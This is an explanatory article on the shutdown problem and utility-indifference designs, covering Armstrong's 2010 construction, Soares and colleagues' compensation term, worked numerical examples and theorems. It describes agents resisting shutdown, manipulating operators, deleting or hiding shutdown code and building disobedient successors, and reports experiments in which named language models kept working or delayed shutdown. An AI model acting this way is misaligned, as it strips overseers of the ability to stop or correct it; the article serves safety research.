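# Utility indifference and counterfactual designs for agents that can be shut down

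## What the shutdown problem asks for

Utility indifference is a family of designs for artificial agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Each design adjusts what the agent values so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown or a change to its goals. Armstrong (2010) first expressed the idea mathematically in a technical report, *Utility indifference*. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, describes the problem these designs are meant to solve and calls it the shutdown problem: how to build a capable agent that stops when people tell it to, leaves the decision to them, and otherwise gets on with its work.

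### Why an agent would resist

Most of this literature relies on one model of choice, expected-utility maximisation. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online tutorial on the 2015 paper, illustrates this with a gambler who values every dollar equally. A one-in-six chance of $100, with $10 otherwise, is worth $25 to him. A coin flip for the same prizes is worth $55, so he takes the coin flip. He will also accept a smaller prize in exchange for better odds. If the casino cuts the $100 prize to $90 but raises his chance of winning it from a half to three quarters, the gamble is worth $70, and he accepts.

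A robot whose utility function counts paperclips can face the same choice as the gambler. In this example, it makes 100 paperclips if it runs all day and 10 if its operators stop it early, and it thinks there is a one-half chance that they will. It can halve that chance by persuading them to let it run, but this takes working time and reduces a full day's output to 90. As in the gambler's case, the expected totals are 70 if it persuades them and 55 if it doesn't, so it persuades them. It does this because shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, even though its utility function has no term for survival.

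Omohundro (2008) made the same argument about a chess-playing robot, which without special precautions would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends the argument to almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as the goal of turning oneself off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley adds that readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things can take such talk as shorthand for machines acting as if they did.

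People dispute how much this argument can predict about real systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that agents with those goals will actually pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals, including respect for what people ask of it, might similarly accept shutdown. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the paperclip robot alone to forecast how the systems companies train will behave. It matters less for the shutdown problem as an engineering task, because Soares and colleagues assume that programmers will probably not specify an agent's goals perfectly on the first try, and a faulty specification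 could leave out a reliable respect for requests to stop.

Tests on existing systems give the forecast mixed support. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed in the prompt to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake in the task and that the remaining resistance came largely from one model. He also cites researchers at DeepMind who told three models how to shut themselves down and found that the resistance disappeared.

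Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests at ten points in recorded sessions of computer work and gave seven current models a way to check that each request came from the real operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one software benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in replayed sessions with actual developers. The highest rate for any one model across a whole benchmark was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for instance, put off a shutdown, saying that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. This is roughly what we would expect from the paperclip sum. But Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish a motive, and on the benchmark with the highest rate, the most common stated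 reason was that the request looked suspicious.

### Why a forced halt does not settle it

For simple systems, it is enough to write code that halts the agent when somebody presses a button, regardless of the agent's preferences. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them if it did. Any preferences it has therefore make no difference to whether people can shut it down.

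The answer fails once the agent can reason about the halting code as part of the world. The paperclip robot can predict that those lines will leave it with 90 fewer clips on a day when they halt it. If it can edit its own program, it can delete them, and doing so gives a higher expected number of clips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, makes this point in a wiki article that shares its title with Armstrong's report, *Utility indifference*. He argues that an agent whose code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and which correctly models how the shutdown function affects paperclip output, will remove the function and may hide the fact that it no longer works. Self-editing does not require an exotic ability. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its own environment,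 and can act on it in versatile enough ways, can in principle change its source code.

Even an agent that cannot change its own code can try to avoid shutdown in other ways. It can build a second agent that lacks the halting function, copy itself to other servers, or cut people off from its power supply. It can also manipulate the people who would shut it down. Armstrong's report opens with an AI whose makers distrust it and have wired it to explosives, with a person in a room ready to detonate them. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonators or the person, which Armstrong calls "a slight extra difficulty" for a very intelligent system.

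Designers therefore have to change the agent's values so that it would keep the halting function even if it could delete it, and would write one if it found none.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues model the shutdown problem in three steps. First, the agent takes an action from a finite list. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes whether they pressed it, and perhaps other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which can be to shut down.

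For each first action *a*₁ the agent has a probability *p*(*o*; *a*₁) of making each observation *o*. This is where manipulation enters the model: if lying to the programmers at the first step makes a press less likely, the probabilities register it. A utility function *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent plans backwards. It works out the best second action for every combination of first action and observation, and then chooses the first action with the highest value of

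Σₒ *p*(*o*; *a*₁) × *U*(*a*₁, *o*, best *a*₂).

The programmers have two utility functions to build *U* from. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and the reason for having a button is that the attempt may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, makes shutting down safely the best course once somebody has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given while admitting that this is unrealistic, since defining a safe shutdown is a hard problem of its own. What they look for is a way to combine the two that meets at least these conditions:

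1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents, successors included, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination scores the outcome by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. An agent built this way shuts down on command, but until then it can gain by causing or preventing the command. If the robot scores 100 for a full day's running and 10 for an orderly shutdown, it will give up some work to prevent a press, as before. Suppose the designers raise the score for shutting down to 200. If the robot leaves the button alone, with even odds of a press, it expects 150. If it gives up 10 clips' worth of work to raise the probability of a press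 to three quarters, it expects 172.5, so it will now give up work to have itself shut down. Soares and colleagues regard this second failure as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it.

The problem goes away, at least in this example, if the two scores are equal. Utility indifference adds an amount, called the compensation term, to the shutdown utility to try to keep the scores equal as the agent's circumstances change. Thornley shows that the difficulty does not depend on expected utility. Under weaker conditions, an agent that merely has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly.

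The last two conditions on the list rule out trivial solutions. A machine that never does anything would obey every shutdown command and never interfere with the button, but it would be useless. Thornley points out that if the only agents designers can make safe to switch off are useless, developers may build useful ones that are unsafe. The condition on successors rules out an agent that shuts down on command but leaves software it wrote running.

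In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press from the list, since he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. The ban is too broad as worded. Soares and colleagues fear an agent that seeks the press for the payoff attached to it, but the ban also covers an agent that makes a press more likely by reporting a dangerous fault in itself, and its operators would presumably want that report. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, go further and require the agent to keep a human well enough informed to ask for shutdown when shutdown would do good. They also require that shutting down cause no harm.

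In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions. Researchers still compare later proposals against the same list. For example, the construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is meant to satisfy every condition except the one about successors, which is left to an extension.

### Correction in general, and the case against penalties

Soares and colleagues say they do not expect anyone to install their button on a real machine. They chose it because shutdown is the bluntest form of correction, and because the model is small enough that they can calculate an agent's incentive to resist instead of guessing at it. Yudkowsky's wiki article adds a reason to expect the lessons to apply beyond the button. If programmers want an agent to learn its values from their feedback, its goal depends on something it observes, as the robot's goal depends on the button.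 The agent may then gain by influencing the feedback, just as the robot gains by influencing whether the button is pressed.

The shutdown problem is part of a wider goal, corrigibility. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new systems.

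Indifference is narrower than corrigibility. It is one proposed way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, which is only one part of corrigibility. An agent is indifferent to the button if its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses it, and such an agent can still be hostile. Armstrong gives the example of an AI wired to explosives. Once the AI is indifferent to being blown up, it may still defect, but it will most likely do so without first seizing the detonator, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The people in the room therefore keep their chance to destroy it. A corrigible AI would not plot against them at all, and it would tell them if a wire to the explosives came loose.

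A more direct approach would be to leave U_N alone and subtract points for actions such as deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, or building agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject it. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and believes that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. If they find out, they will change its utility function, which is a loss by the standard of U, so the agent gains if they go on believing that U and U* are the same. A penalty for deception does not remove that gain, and it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition. If the definition covers only false statements, for instance, a misleading selection of true ones goes unpenalised. Soares and colleagues add that it hardly matters whether the search succeeds, because programmers who have set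 a computer to look for something that would harm them if found have "already done something wrong". They compare the problem to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The argument is strongest when somebody has to define the penalty in advance and the agent can search more thoroughly than that person. It does not show that penalties are worthless in weaker systems, and Soares and colleagues offer no experiment. They are similarly doubtful of making the agent uncertain about its own goal. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to restrain it by expressing displeasure. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off while it was drugging them.

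## Compensating the agent: how indifference is constructed

A penalty for resisting shutdown gives the agent a reason not to resist, but leaves its original reason to resist in place. Utility indifference is meant to remove that original reason by changing the score the agent gets for shutting down, but the right score is hard to find.

### A fixed score for shutdown

For the simple combination of U_N and U_S, Soares and colleagues start with a U_S that has only two values, a higher one for shutting down after a press and a lower one for anything else. On its own, this function produces the same behaviour whatever the two values are. An agent that scores shutdown at 6 and everything else at 0 makes the same choices as one that scores them at 600 and 500, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which action scores highest. The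 higher value matters once designers combine U_S and U_N into one function, because the agent then compares what it gets after a press with what it gets without one.

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of U_N for continuing its work and *c* units for shutting down, and there is a one-half chance that its operators will press the button. The agent can block the button or force a press, and either action reduces U_N by 1. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 5 + *c*/2. If it blocks the button, it gets 9. If it forces a press, it gets *c*, and the reduction makes no difference because U_N counts only if nobody presses.

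| Score for shutting down (*c*) | Leave the button alone | Block it | Force a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | blocks it |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 | forces a press |

Blocking the button is better for the agent than leaving it alone when 9 is more than 5 + *c*/2, which means *c* is below 8. Forcing a press is better than leaving it alone when *c* is more than 5 + *c*/2, which means *c* is above 10. The agent leaves the button alone only when *c* is between 8 and 10.

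Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Their Theorem 1 concerns any action that lowers the probability of a press at some cost in U_N. For each such action there is a threshold, ζ, and the agent prefers the action to its default whenever *c* is below ζ. The proof supplies a formula for it:

ζ = *v* − χ × *p*/δ

Here *v* is what the action is worth if nobody presses, χ is its cost, *p* is the probability of no press if the agent takes the default action, and δ is the amount by which the costly action raises that probability. In the example, ζ is 9 − 1 × 0.5/0.5, or 8. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the costly action makes a press more likely. For any such action, there is a value of *c* above which the agent prefers it, which is 10 in the example. Thornley later proved three similar theorems from weaker assumptions.

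Some actions of this kind are not manipulative. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra effort to make a new subagent correctable. Its programmers may then trust it more and be less inclined to press the button. The extra effort lowers the probability of a press, but nobody would object to it. The theorems show only that if a manipulative action of this form is available, a badly chosen *c* will make the agent take it.

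The safe range also depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating people. If blocking the button reduces its utility by *x* units, the agent blocks it whenever *c* is below 10 − 2*x*. The safe range starts at 8 when *x* is 1 and at 9.8 when *x* is 0.1. An agent that is good at influencing people will presumably lose little by doing so, so the designers need a *c* very close to 10, the most that U_N offers without a press. Soares and colleagues set *c* equal to this maximum.

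A value of *c* that is right at first can become wrong when the agent's prospects change. Suppose the agent wins a lottery and the money raises the value of carrying on from 10 to 1,000. If *c* is still 10, the agent expects 505 if it leaves the button alone and 999 if it blocks it, so it would give up almost 495 units of U_N to prevent a press. If carrying on instead falls in value to 2, the agent expects 6 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it forces a press. To set *c* correctly, the designers would need to know the agent's prospects before they build it and foresee every change in them.

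### Armstrong's construction

In his 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, Armstrong considers an AI that its makers can destroy with explosives. The AI would have no reason to take over the detonator if being blown up scored the same as defecting successfully. To write that score down, however, the makers would have to know what defection is worth to the AI. Armstrong remarks that if they knew this, they would want to set the value "to zero or minus infinity immediately". He therefore looks for a procedure that makes the scores equal without anyone having to know what they are.

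The procedure needs a chance event, X, which comes out as either 1 or 0. X is part of the detonator. The explosives go off if it comes out as 1, which it almost always does. The AI starts with a utility function *u*, which its makers can alter even if they don't understand its consequences, and they convert it into a new function, *v*, as follows:

1. Take all the possible worlds in which X happens and sort them into groups, so that two worlds are in the same group if they have the same history up to X. Call one such group E.
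2. Split E into E₁, the worlds where X comes out as 1, and E₀, the worlds where it comes out as 0.
3. Work out the average of *u* over each half, weighting each world by its probability. Call the averages U(E₁) and U(E₀).
4. In every world of E₁, set *v* to *u* − U(E₁) + U(E₀). In all other worlds, including those where X never happens, leave *v* equal to *u*.

Suppose that surviving is worth 10 to the AI, destruction is worth 0, and X has a 99% chance of being 1. Before the measurement, the AI can shield some of its hardware. Shielding would reduce the value of surviving to 9, but the AI would still get 6 if the explosives went off. Under *u*, it expects 0.1 without the shield and 6.03 with it, so it builds the shield. Under *v*, the history without a shield gets a shift of +10 in the worlds where X = 1, which makes it worth 10 whatever the value of X. The history with a shield gets a shift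 of +3 in those worlds, which makes it worth 9 either way, so the AI does not build the shield. If cutting the wire to the explosives would reduce the value of surviving by 1, that option is also worth 9, so the AI does not cut it.

The proof that this always works has two parts. The first is that the two halves of a group have the same average under *v*. In E₀ nothing has changed, so the average is U(E₀). In E₁ every world has moved by the same amount, so the average has moved by that amount too:

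U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀)

If *p* is the probability that X = 1, the whole group is worth *p* × U(E₀) + (1 − *p*) × U(E₀). This equals U(E₀) for any *p*, so the AI gains nothing from a change in *p*.

The second part deals with what the AI might learn before X happens. The worlds in a group are indistinguishable until X, so whatever the AI learns before then rules out either the whole group or none of it. It therefore can't rule out some of the worlds in E₁ but none in E₀, which could make the averages differ.

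An example in the forum discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation* shows why the groups have to be this fine. An AI does not know whether a backup copy of it exists. If there is a backup, it scores every outcome at 2. If there is none, it scores destruction at 0 and survival at 2. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and its makers use one shift for both. The average score is 1 if X comes out as 1 and 2 if X comes out as 0, so they add 1 to the score when X is 1. The AI is now indifferent. But if it finds out that it has no backup, destruction scores 1 and survival scores 2, so it has a reason to interfere again. In Armstrong's formal version, the worlds with a backup and those without have different histories, so they can get different shifts. When X is 1, worlds with a backup get no shift and worlds without one get a shift of 2, so every outcome scores 2 whatever the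 AI finds out.

An AI that can't yet tell two histories apart may start with a rough shift that covers both and refine it later. Armstrong proves that this refinement does not change the average over both histories, which stays at 2 in the backup example. He suggests that people who have only a crude version of the AI's utility function can use this result to check that the two averages match for any broad class of histories they can recognise.

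The proof establishes indifference only until X is measured. Suppose the explosives fail one time in ten, and a failure leaves the AI with its full 10. The average of *u* over the worlds where X = 1 is then 1, so the shift is +9. Destruction scores 9 and a failure scores 19, for a probability-weighted average of 10. But once X is 1, the AI strongly prefers a failure to an explosion, so it has a reason to use any delay between the measurement and the blast to make the explosives fail. Armstrong's AI never comes to want to stop, so something else has to stop it.

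Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement for X, or perhaps a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The probability of an ordinary chance event partly reflects what the AI doesn't know, so it can change as the AI learns more, while the probability of a quantum measurement's result stays constant. Also, if the AI could predict the result and was certain that X would come out as 1, the worlds in E₀ would have a total probability of zero, and their average would be zero divided by zero. Armstrong gave a third reason in the forum discussion, after someone suggested that an indifferent agent might bet on a lottery and arrange to die if it lost. He replied that the two halves of a group share the same lottery result, so the agent can't exchange a loss for a win.

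Another participant proposed getting the same behaviour more simply, by setting the AI's probability for the worlds where X = 1 to zero and scaling up the others to compensate. Armstrong agreed that the AI would make the same choices, but he didn't want it to believe something false. It might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. And if X did come out as 1, it would know that something it had thought impossible had happened. With the shifted utilities, the AI acts as though X will come out as 0 but keeps an accurate estimate of the odds.

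The same participant doubted that indifference would help much in this scenario. The person in the room could call the power plant or use another switch, so the AI would still have reason to avoid alarming them, and it would seem cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure it knew of. Armstrong answered that the AI might deal with those other countermeasures first, which would give people some time, and conceded that the explosives were not an ideal example. The objection applies to every design of this type, because an agent that is indifferent to one event still has its ordinary reasons to prevent any other event that would stop it.

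Others asked how anyone could apply a shift to a utility function that might not exist as a separate piece of code. Armstrong answered that applying the shift takes much less understanding of *u* than judging whether *u* will lead to good results. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that *u* exists in a form people can access. Armstrong also admits in his report that people would probably be unable to sort possible worlds into groups, and that leaving the job to the AI is potentially dangerous.

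### From the 2010 report to the 2015 workshop

Yudkowsky's article, *Utility indifference*, credits Armstrong's report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, although the report was about explosives and didn't use the term "shutdown problem". The article also restates the proposal in a form closer to the later work, with two utility functions, one for each position of a switch, and an offset, θ. The offset equals the highest expected utility the agent can get under the first function minus the highest it can get under the second. Armstrong's report has only one utility function and shifts the score of one outcome of a chance event.

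The idea was slow to gain support. When Armstrong (2012) returned to it on the forum LessWrong in *Trapping AIs via utility indifference*, one commenter asked whether readers hadn't criticised it heavily the last time.

In June 2014 Armstrong applied the idea to changes in an agent's goals in a forum post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. To explain the size of the compensation, he imagines someone trying to persuade a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity to switch to Oxfam. The donor thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good, so £9 a day to the malaria charity is enough to make up for the switch. Similarly, an agent that is about to lose its present goal should get the difference between the utility it expects if it keeps the goal and the utility it expects if it doesn't. Since designers write the agent's utility function, they can compensate it by adding a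 constant to its utility, without changing anything else in the world.

The post also corrects the easy mistake of measuring both sides of the difference by the agent's present utility function, which is the one it is using when it decides whether to resist. Call the present function *v* and the new one *w*. Armstrong measures the second side by *w*, so the constant is the expected value of *v* if the goal stays the same, minus the expected value of *w* if it changes. To see why using *v* for both sides fails, suppose *w* is *v* with 10 subtracted from every score. The agent would behave the same way with either function, so by *v*'s measure it loses nothing in the change and gets no compensation. But all its scores would be 10 lower afterwards, so it resists. If *w* is instead *v* with 10 added, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 units to bring the change about. Armstrong's constant is +10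 in the first case, which cancels the loss exactly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong's three co-authors worked, released the paper on corrigibility in October 2014. Its announcement, *New paper* (2014), described the problem as still "wide-open". Soares and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The workshop also accepted a paper by Armstrong alone, *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which Soares and colleagues cite as the source of their technique. It looks at agents that learn their values and might manipulate the learning process. Armstrong reports that this problem has a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over several utility functions, but that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind. For agents that can change their utility functions more freely, he adapts his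 2010 idea.

### The compensation term of 2015

Soares and colleagues put the idea into their three-step model. They no longer restrict U_S to two values. It can now depend on the first action as well as the last, so that it can give a low score to an agent that shuts itself down after building a successor that won't. The combined utility function is

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_N(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if there is no press,
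*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = U_S(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if there is a press,

and the compensation term is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁].

The first expression on the right is the average of U_N over the cases in which nobody presses the button, given that the agent has taken action *a*₁. The second is the average of U_S over the cases in which somebody does. Soares and colleagues call the first a bonus, which makes up for what the agent would have achieved without a press and so removes its reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty, which takes away what the agent expects to get from U_S and so removes its reason to cause a press. Together they make up the constant from the forum post, with U_N as the old goal and U_S as the new one.

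The earlier agent blocked the button because it scored 10 for carrying on and 6 for shutting down. If it now leaves the button alone, *f* is 10 − 6 = 4, and shutting down is worth 6 + 4 = 10, the same as carrying on. If it instead spends 1 unit on blocking the button, and blocking works 99 times in 100, it gets 9 if nobody presses. In the rare case of a press, *f* is 9 − 6 = 3, so shutting down is worth 6 + 3 = 9 as well. Forcing a press with the same reliability also gives 9 in both cases. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10 and interfering in either direction is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

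If shutting down scores 12, which previously made the agent force a press, *f* becomes −2 for leaving the button alone and −3 for interfering, and the totals are still 10 and 9. The designers no longer have to pick the right *c*, since *f* cancels whatever value they choose. This also slightly improves on fixing *c* at 10. With *c* fixed, an agent that could make a press certain did equally well by forcing one or leaving the button alone, because a press scored 10 even if the agent had spent a unit to cause it. With *f*, spending that unit lowers the bonus, so interfering reduces the agent's total even when somebody presses the button.

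In the first version of the example, blocking and forcing were completely reliable. Here they have a 1% chance of failure because, if forcing made a press certain, there would be no cases without a press over which to average U_N, and *f* would be undefined. Armstrong intended his quantum measurement to prevent this division of zero by zero.

Because *f* depends only on the first action, its definition is not circular, even though the two averages in it depend on the agent's last action and the agent chooses that action using *U*, which contains *f*. By the time the agent makes its last choice after a press, *f*(*a*₁) is a fixed number that adds the same amount to every option, so the best option is the same as under U_S alone. The agent can therefore first find its best last action after a press using U_S, and its best last action without a press using U_N. It then uses these to calculate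 the two averages and *f*, and finally compares first actions.

Theorem 3 follows immediately from this. It states that an agent that observes a press acts exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would. The 2010 construction lacked this property, so Armstrong's AI still wants to survive after the measurement has gone against it. After a press, this agent wants to shut down safely, provided its designers have written U_S well. Nalisnick notes in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that the agent is indifferent to shutdown when it chooses its first action but not when it chooses its second.

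The main result concerns the first action. If there is no press, the expected value of *U* is E[U_N | no press; *a*₁], because *U* is simply U_N in that case. If there is a press, it is

E[U_S | press; *a*₁] + E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁].

The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] again. Since the agent expects the same amount in both cases, the probability of a press drops out, and

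E[*U*; *a*₁] = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁].

By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher expected U_N given no press, however much the actions differ in the probability of a press or in their value under U_S. In particular, it won't give up even a tiny amount of U_N just to make a press more or less likely, which rules out the sacrifices described in Theorems 1 and 2.

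According to Theorem 5 of Soares and colleagues, the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it had the utility function U_N and believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent goes on acting like a U_N agent. As with Armstrong's shifted utilities, the agent's beliefs are unaffected. It may think a press 99% likely and say so if asked, but this probability doesn't affect its plans.

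The lottery no longer causes trouble if the agent keeps the compensation up to date. In the three-step model, one *f* for each first action is enough, but Soares and colleagues note that an agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. In the histories where it has won and carrying on is worth 1,000, the bonus is also 1,000. Shutdown scores 6, so *f* is 994 and the agent gains nothing by blocking the button. The designers do not need to foresee the win, because the calculation uses the agent's own estimate of what it could achieve. However, the agent must make this estimate at every point where somebody might press the button, and the 2015 paper does not discuss how a real system would do so.

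Measured against the five conditions, the design shuts down on command and otherwise pursues U_N, but it does so while ignoring the possibility of being stopped. Nalisnick lists this as a limitation, since people may want an agent to take into account that they can switch it off. He adds that the design depends on a vigilant person who inspects the agent's first action and presses the button when necessary. The agent does not help with either task.

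The bans on causing and preventing a press hold only in part. The agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press as such, but the average in Theorem 4 covers only the cases without a press. The agent can raise that average by arranging for a press to coincide with bad luck, for instance with a mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands the wrong way. The condition on successors fails altogether. By Theorem 4, the agent would not give up any U_N to make the software it writes obey the button, a result Soares and colleagues state separately as Theorem 6.

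## Why an indifferent agent does not look after its shutdown button

The compensation term removes what the agent could gain by causing or preventing a press. It also removes what the agent could gain by keeping the shutdown mechanism in working order.

### The construction machines

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project in which software it writes will control all the heavy machinery. The agent can write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power. Suppose that with this software the project is worth 10 units of U_N if nobody presses the button, and a press leads to a safe shutdown worth 1 unit of U_S. Software that ignores the button is quicker to write, so the project is worth 10.01 units of U_N if nobody presses it. If somebody does, the agent stops but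 the machines carry on, which scores −1,000 under U_S.

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. It knows that runaway machines would be a disaster under U_S, and after a press it would do whatever it still could to stop them. But when it chooses the software, the compensation term grows by all the utility it would lose from a press, plus the extra 0.01.

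Theorem 6 is the general version. If one action is better than another by ε under U_N and worse by δ under U_S, the agent takes it, however small ε is and however large δ is. In this example, ε is 0.01 and δ is 1,001. The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code.

An agent without the compensation term would take more care of its shutdown button. If it simply combined U_N and U_S, it would write the obedient software if it thought the chance of a press was above about 1 in 100,000. But it would also have a reason to block the button. The compensation term removes that reason by making the agent's first choice independent of U_S, but U_S was also its only reason to care whether the machines stop.

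Soares and colleagues trace the failure to the requirement that the agent act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button. A U_N-maximiser sure it would never be stopped would write the quicker software, so an agent that copies its choices must do so too. Any other utility function that led to the same first choices would produce the same machines, so the exact form of the compensation term doesn't matter.

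This puts the fourth condition on the list, that successors obey shutdown commands, in conflict with the fifth, that the agent otherwise maximise U_N. The two are compatible if the fifth is read more loosely, for example as maximising U_N among the plans that keep the machines obedient. But then somebody has to decide how much U_N the agent should give up for that obedience, and Soares and colleagues leave this open. They think this failure is harder to fix than the agent's incentive to make a press coincide with bad luck, because compensating the agent for what it would lose is central to the technique.

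*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a broader impossibility result. Across a certain class of environments, no single reward function meets all five conditions if the agent maximises its discounted total reward. However, these environments include an action that replaces all the agent's later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as the best ordinary reward. A reward-maximiser has an obvious motive to take it, so the result probably has more to do with reward tampering than with maintaining a shutdown button.

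### Recalculating the compensation over time

An agent that runs for weeks has to keep recalculating its compensation, as in the lottery example. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Utility indifference* gives an argument by him and Benja Fallenstein, another co-author of the 2015 paper, that this recalculation goes wrong in one of two ways, depending on which value of the compensation the agent uses when it plans ahead.

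Suppose the agent plans with today's compensation. In the lottery example, where shutting down scores 6, the compensation is 4 before the win and 994 after it. Using today's figure of 4, the agent calculates that accepting shutdown after a win would give it 6 + 4 = 10, when it could have had 1,000. By that measure, recalculating the compensation later makes the agent worse off, so it has a reason to remove the recalculation if it can edit its own code.

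If the agent plans with the values that its later selves will use, it no longer objects to those values, but it also loses nothing by damaging its ability to shut down. If deleting the shutdown function lowers the score for a later press from 6 to −1,000, the compensation after a win rises from 994 to 2,000, and the total is 1,000 either way. The agent behaves as though U_N were its entire utility function, so it will delete the shutdown function for any gain in U_N. The compensation in the 2015 paper works this way because Soares and colleagues give it a separate value for every partial history. Recalculating the compensation keeps a lottery winner from blocking its button, but it also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working.

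Yudkowsky blames the minus sign in front of U_S in the compensation term, on the principle that designers should never put one in front of a utility function. Dropping that part of the term would make the agent careful again, but would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a successful shutdown scores 0, a failed one scores −1,000, and shutdown fails one time in a hundred, so that the average score is −10. With only the bonus of 10 for lost work, a press is worth 0 to the agent, against 10 without a press. The agent would then have a reason to repair the fault and to block the button until it had.

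Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with the machines, but they do not show how. Armstrong's paper for the same workshop, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), suggests otherwise. It considers an agent that knows it will soon switch from one goal to another and can affect how well the second goal will go without harming the first. Armstrong proves that the agent is indifferent between such actions. In the construction example, this is the case where both kinds of software are worth exactly 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer machines that stop. Armstrong acknowledges in a note that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might build subagents without it. He suggests that a small tweak could resolve this, but he doesn't describe one.

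### Sabotage, maintenance and hearing the order

An agent with a shutdown button could have a motive to sabotage the button, to maintain it, or to make sure that the right order gets through. Indifference is meant to remove the motive to sabotage, but it does not give the agent either of the other two.

An indifferent agent has no motive to sabotage its shutdown button, but it may still destroy the button for other reasons. Armstrong points out that it may dismantle the button's wiring if it needs the raw materials. The agent takes the copper even if the gain is only 0.01 units of U_N. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures, though he still thinks it very valuable that the AI has no reason to attack a key weak point. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to have built agents that protect their safety layer.

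The shutdown order can also fail to arrive, or arrive garbled. An indifferent agent that hears only part of the order will weigh U_N against U_S according to how likely it thinks it is that somebody gave the order, so it has some reason to stop if it is unsure. But while it is still choosing its first action, it plans as if nobody will ever give the order, so it has no reason to repair a faulty microphone or to tell its operators what they would need to know to give the right order.

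### Carey and Everitt's definitions

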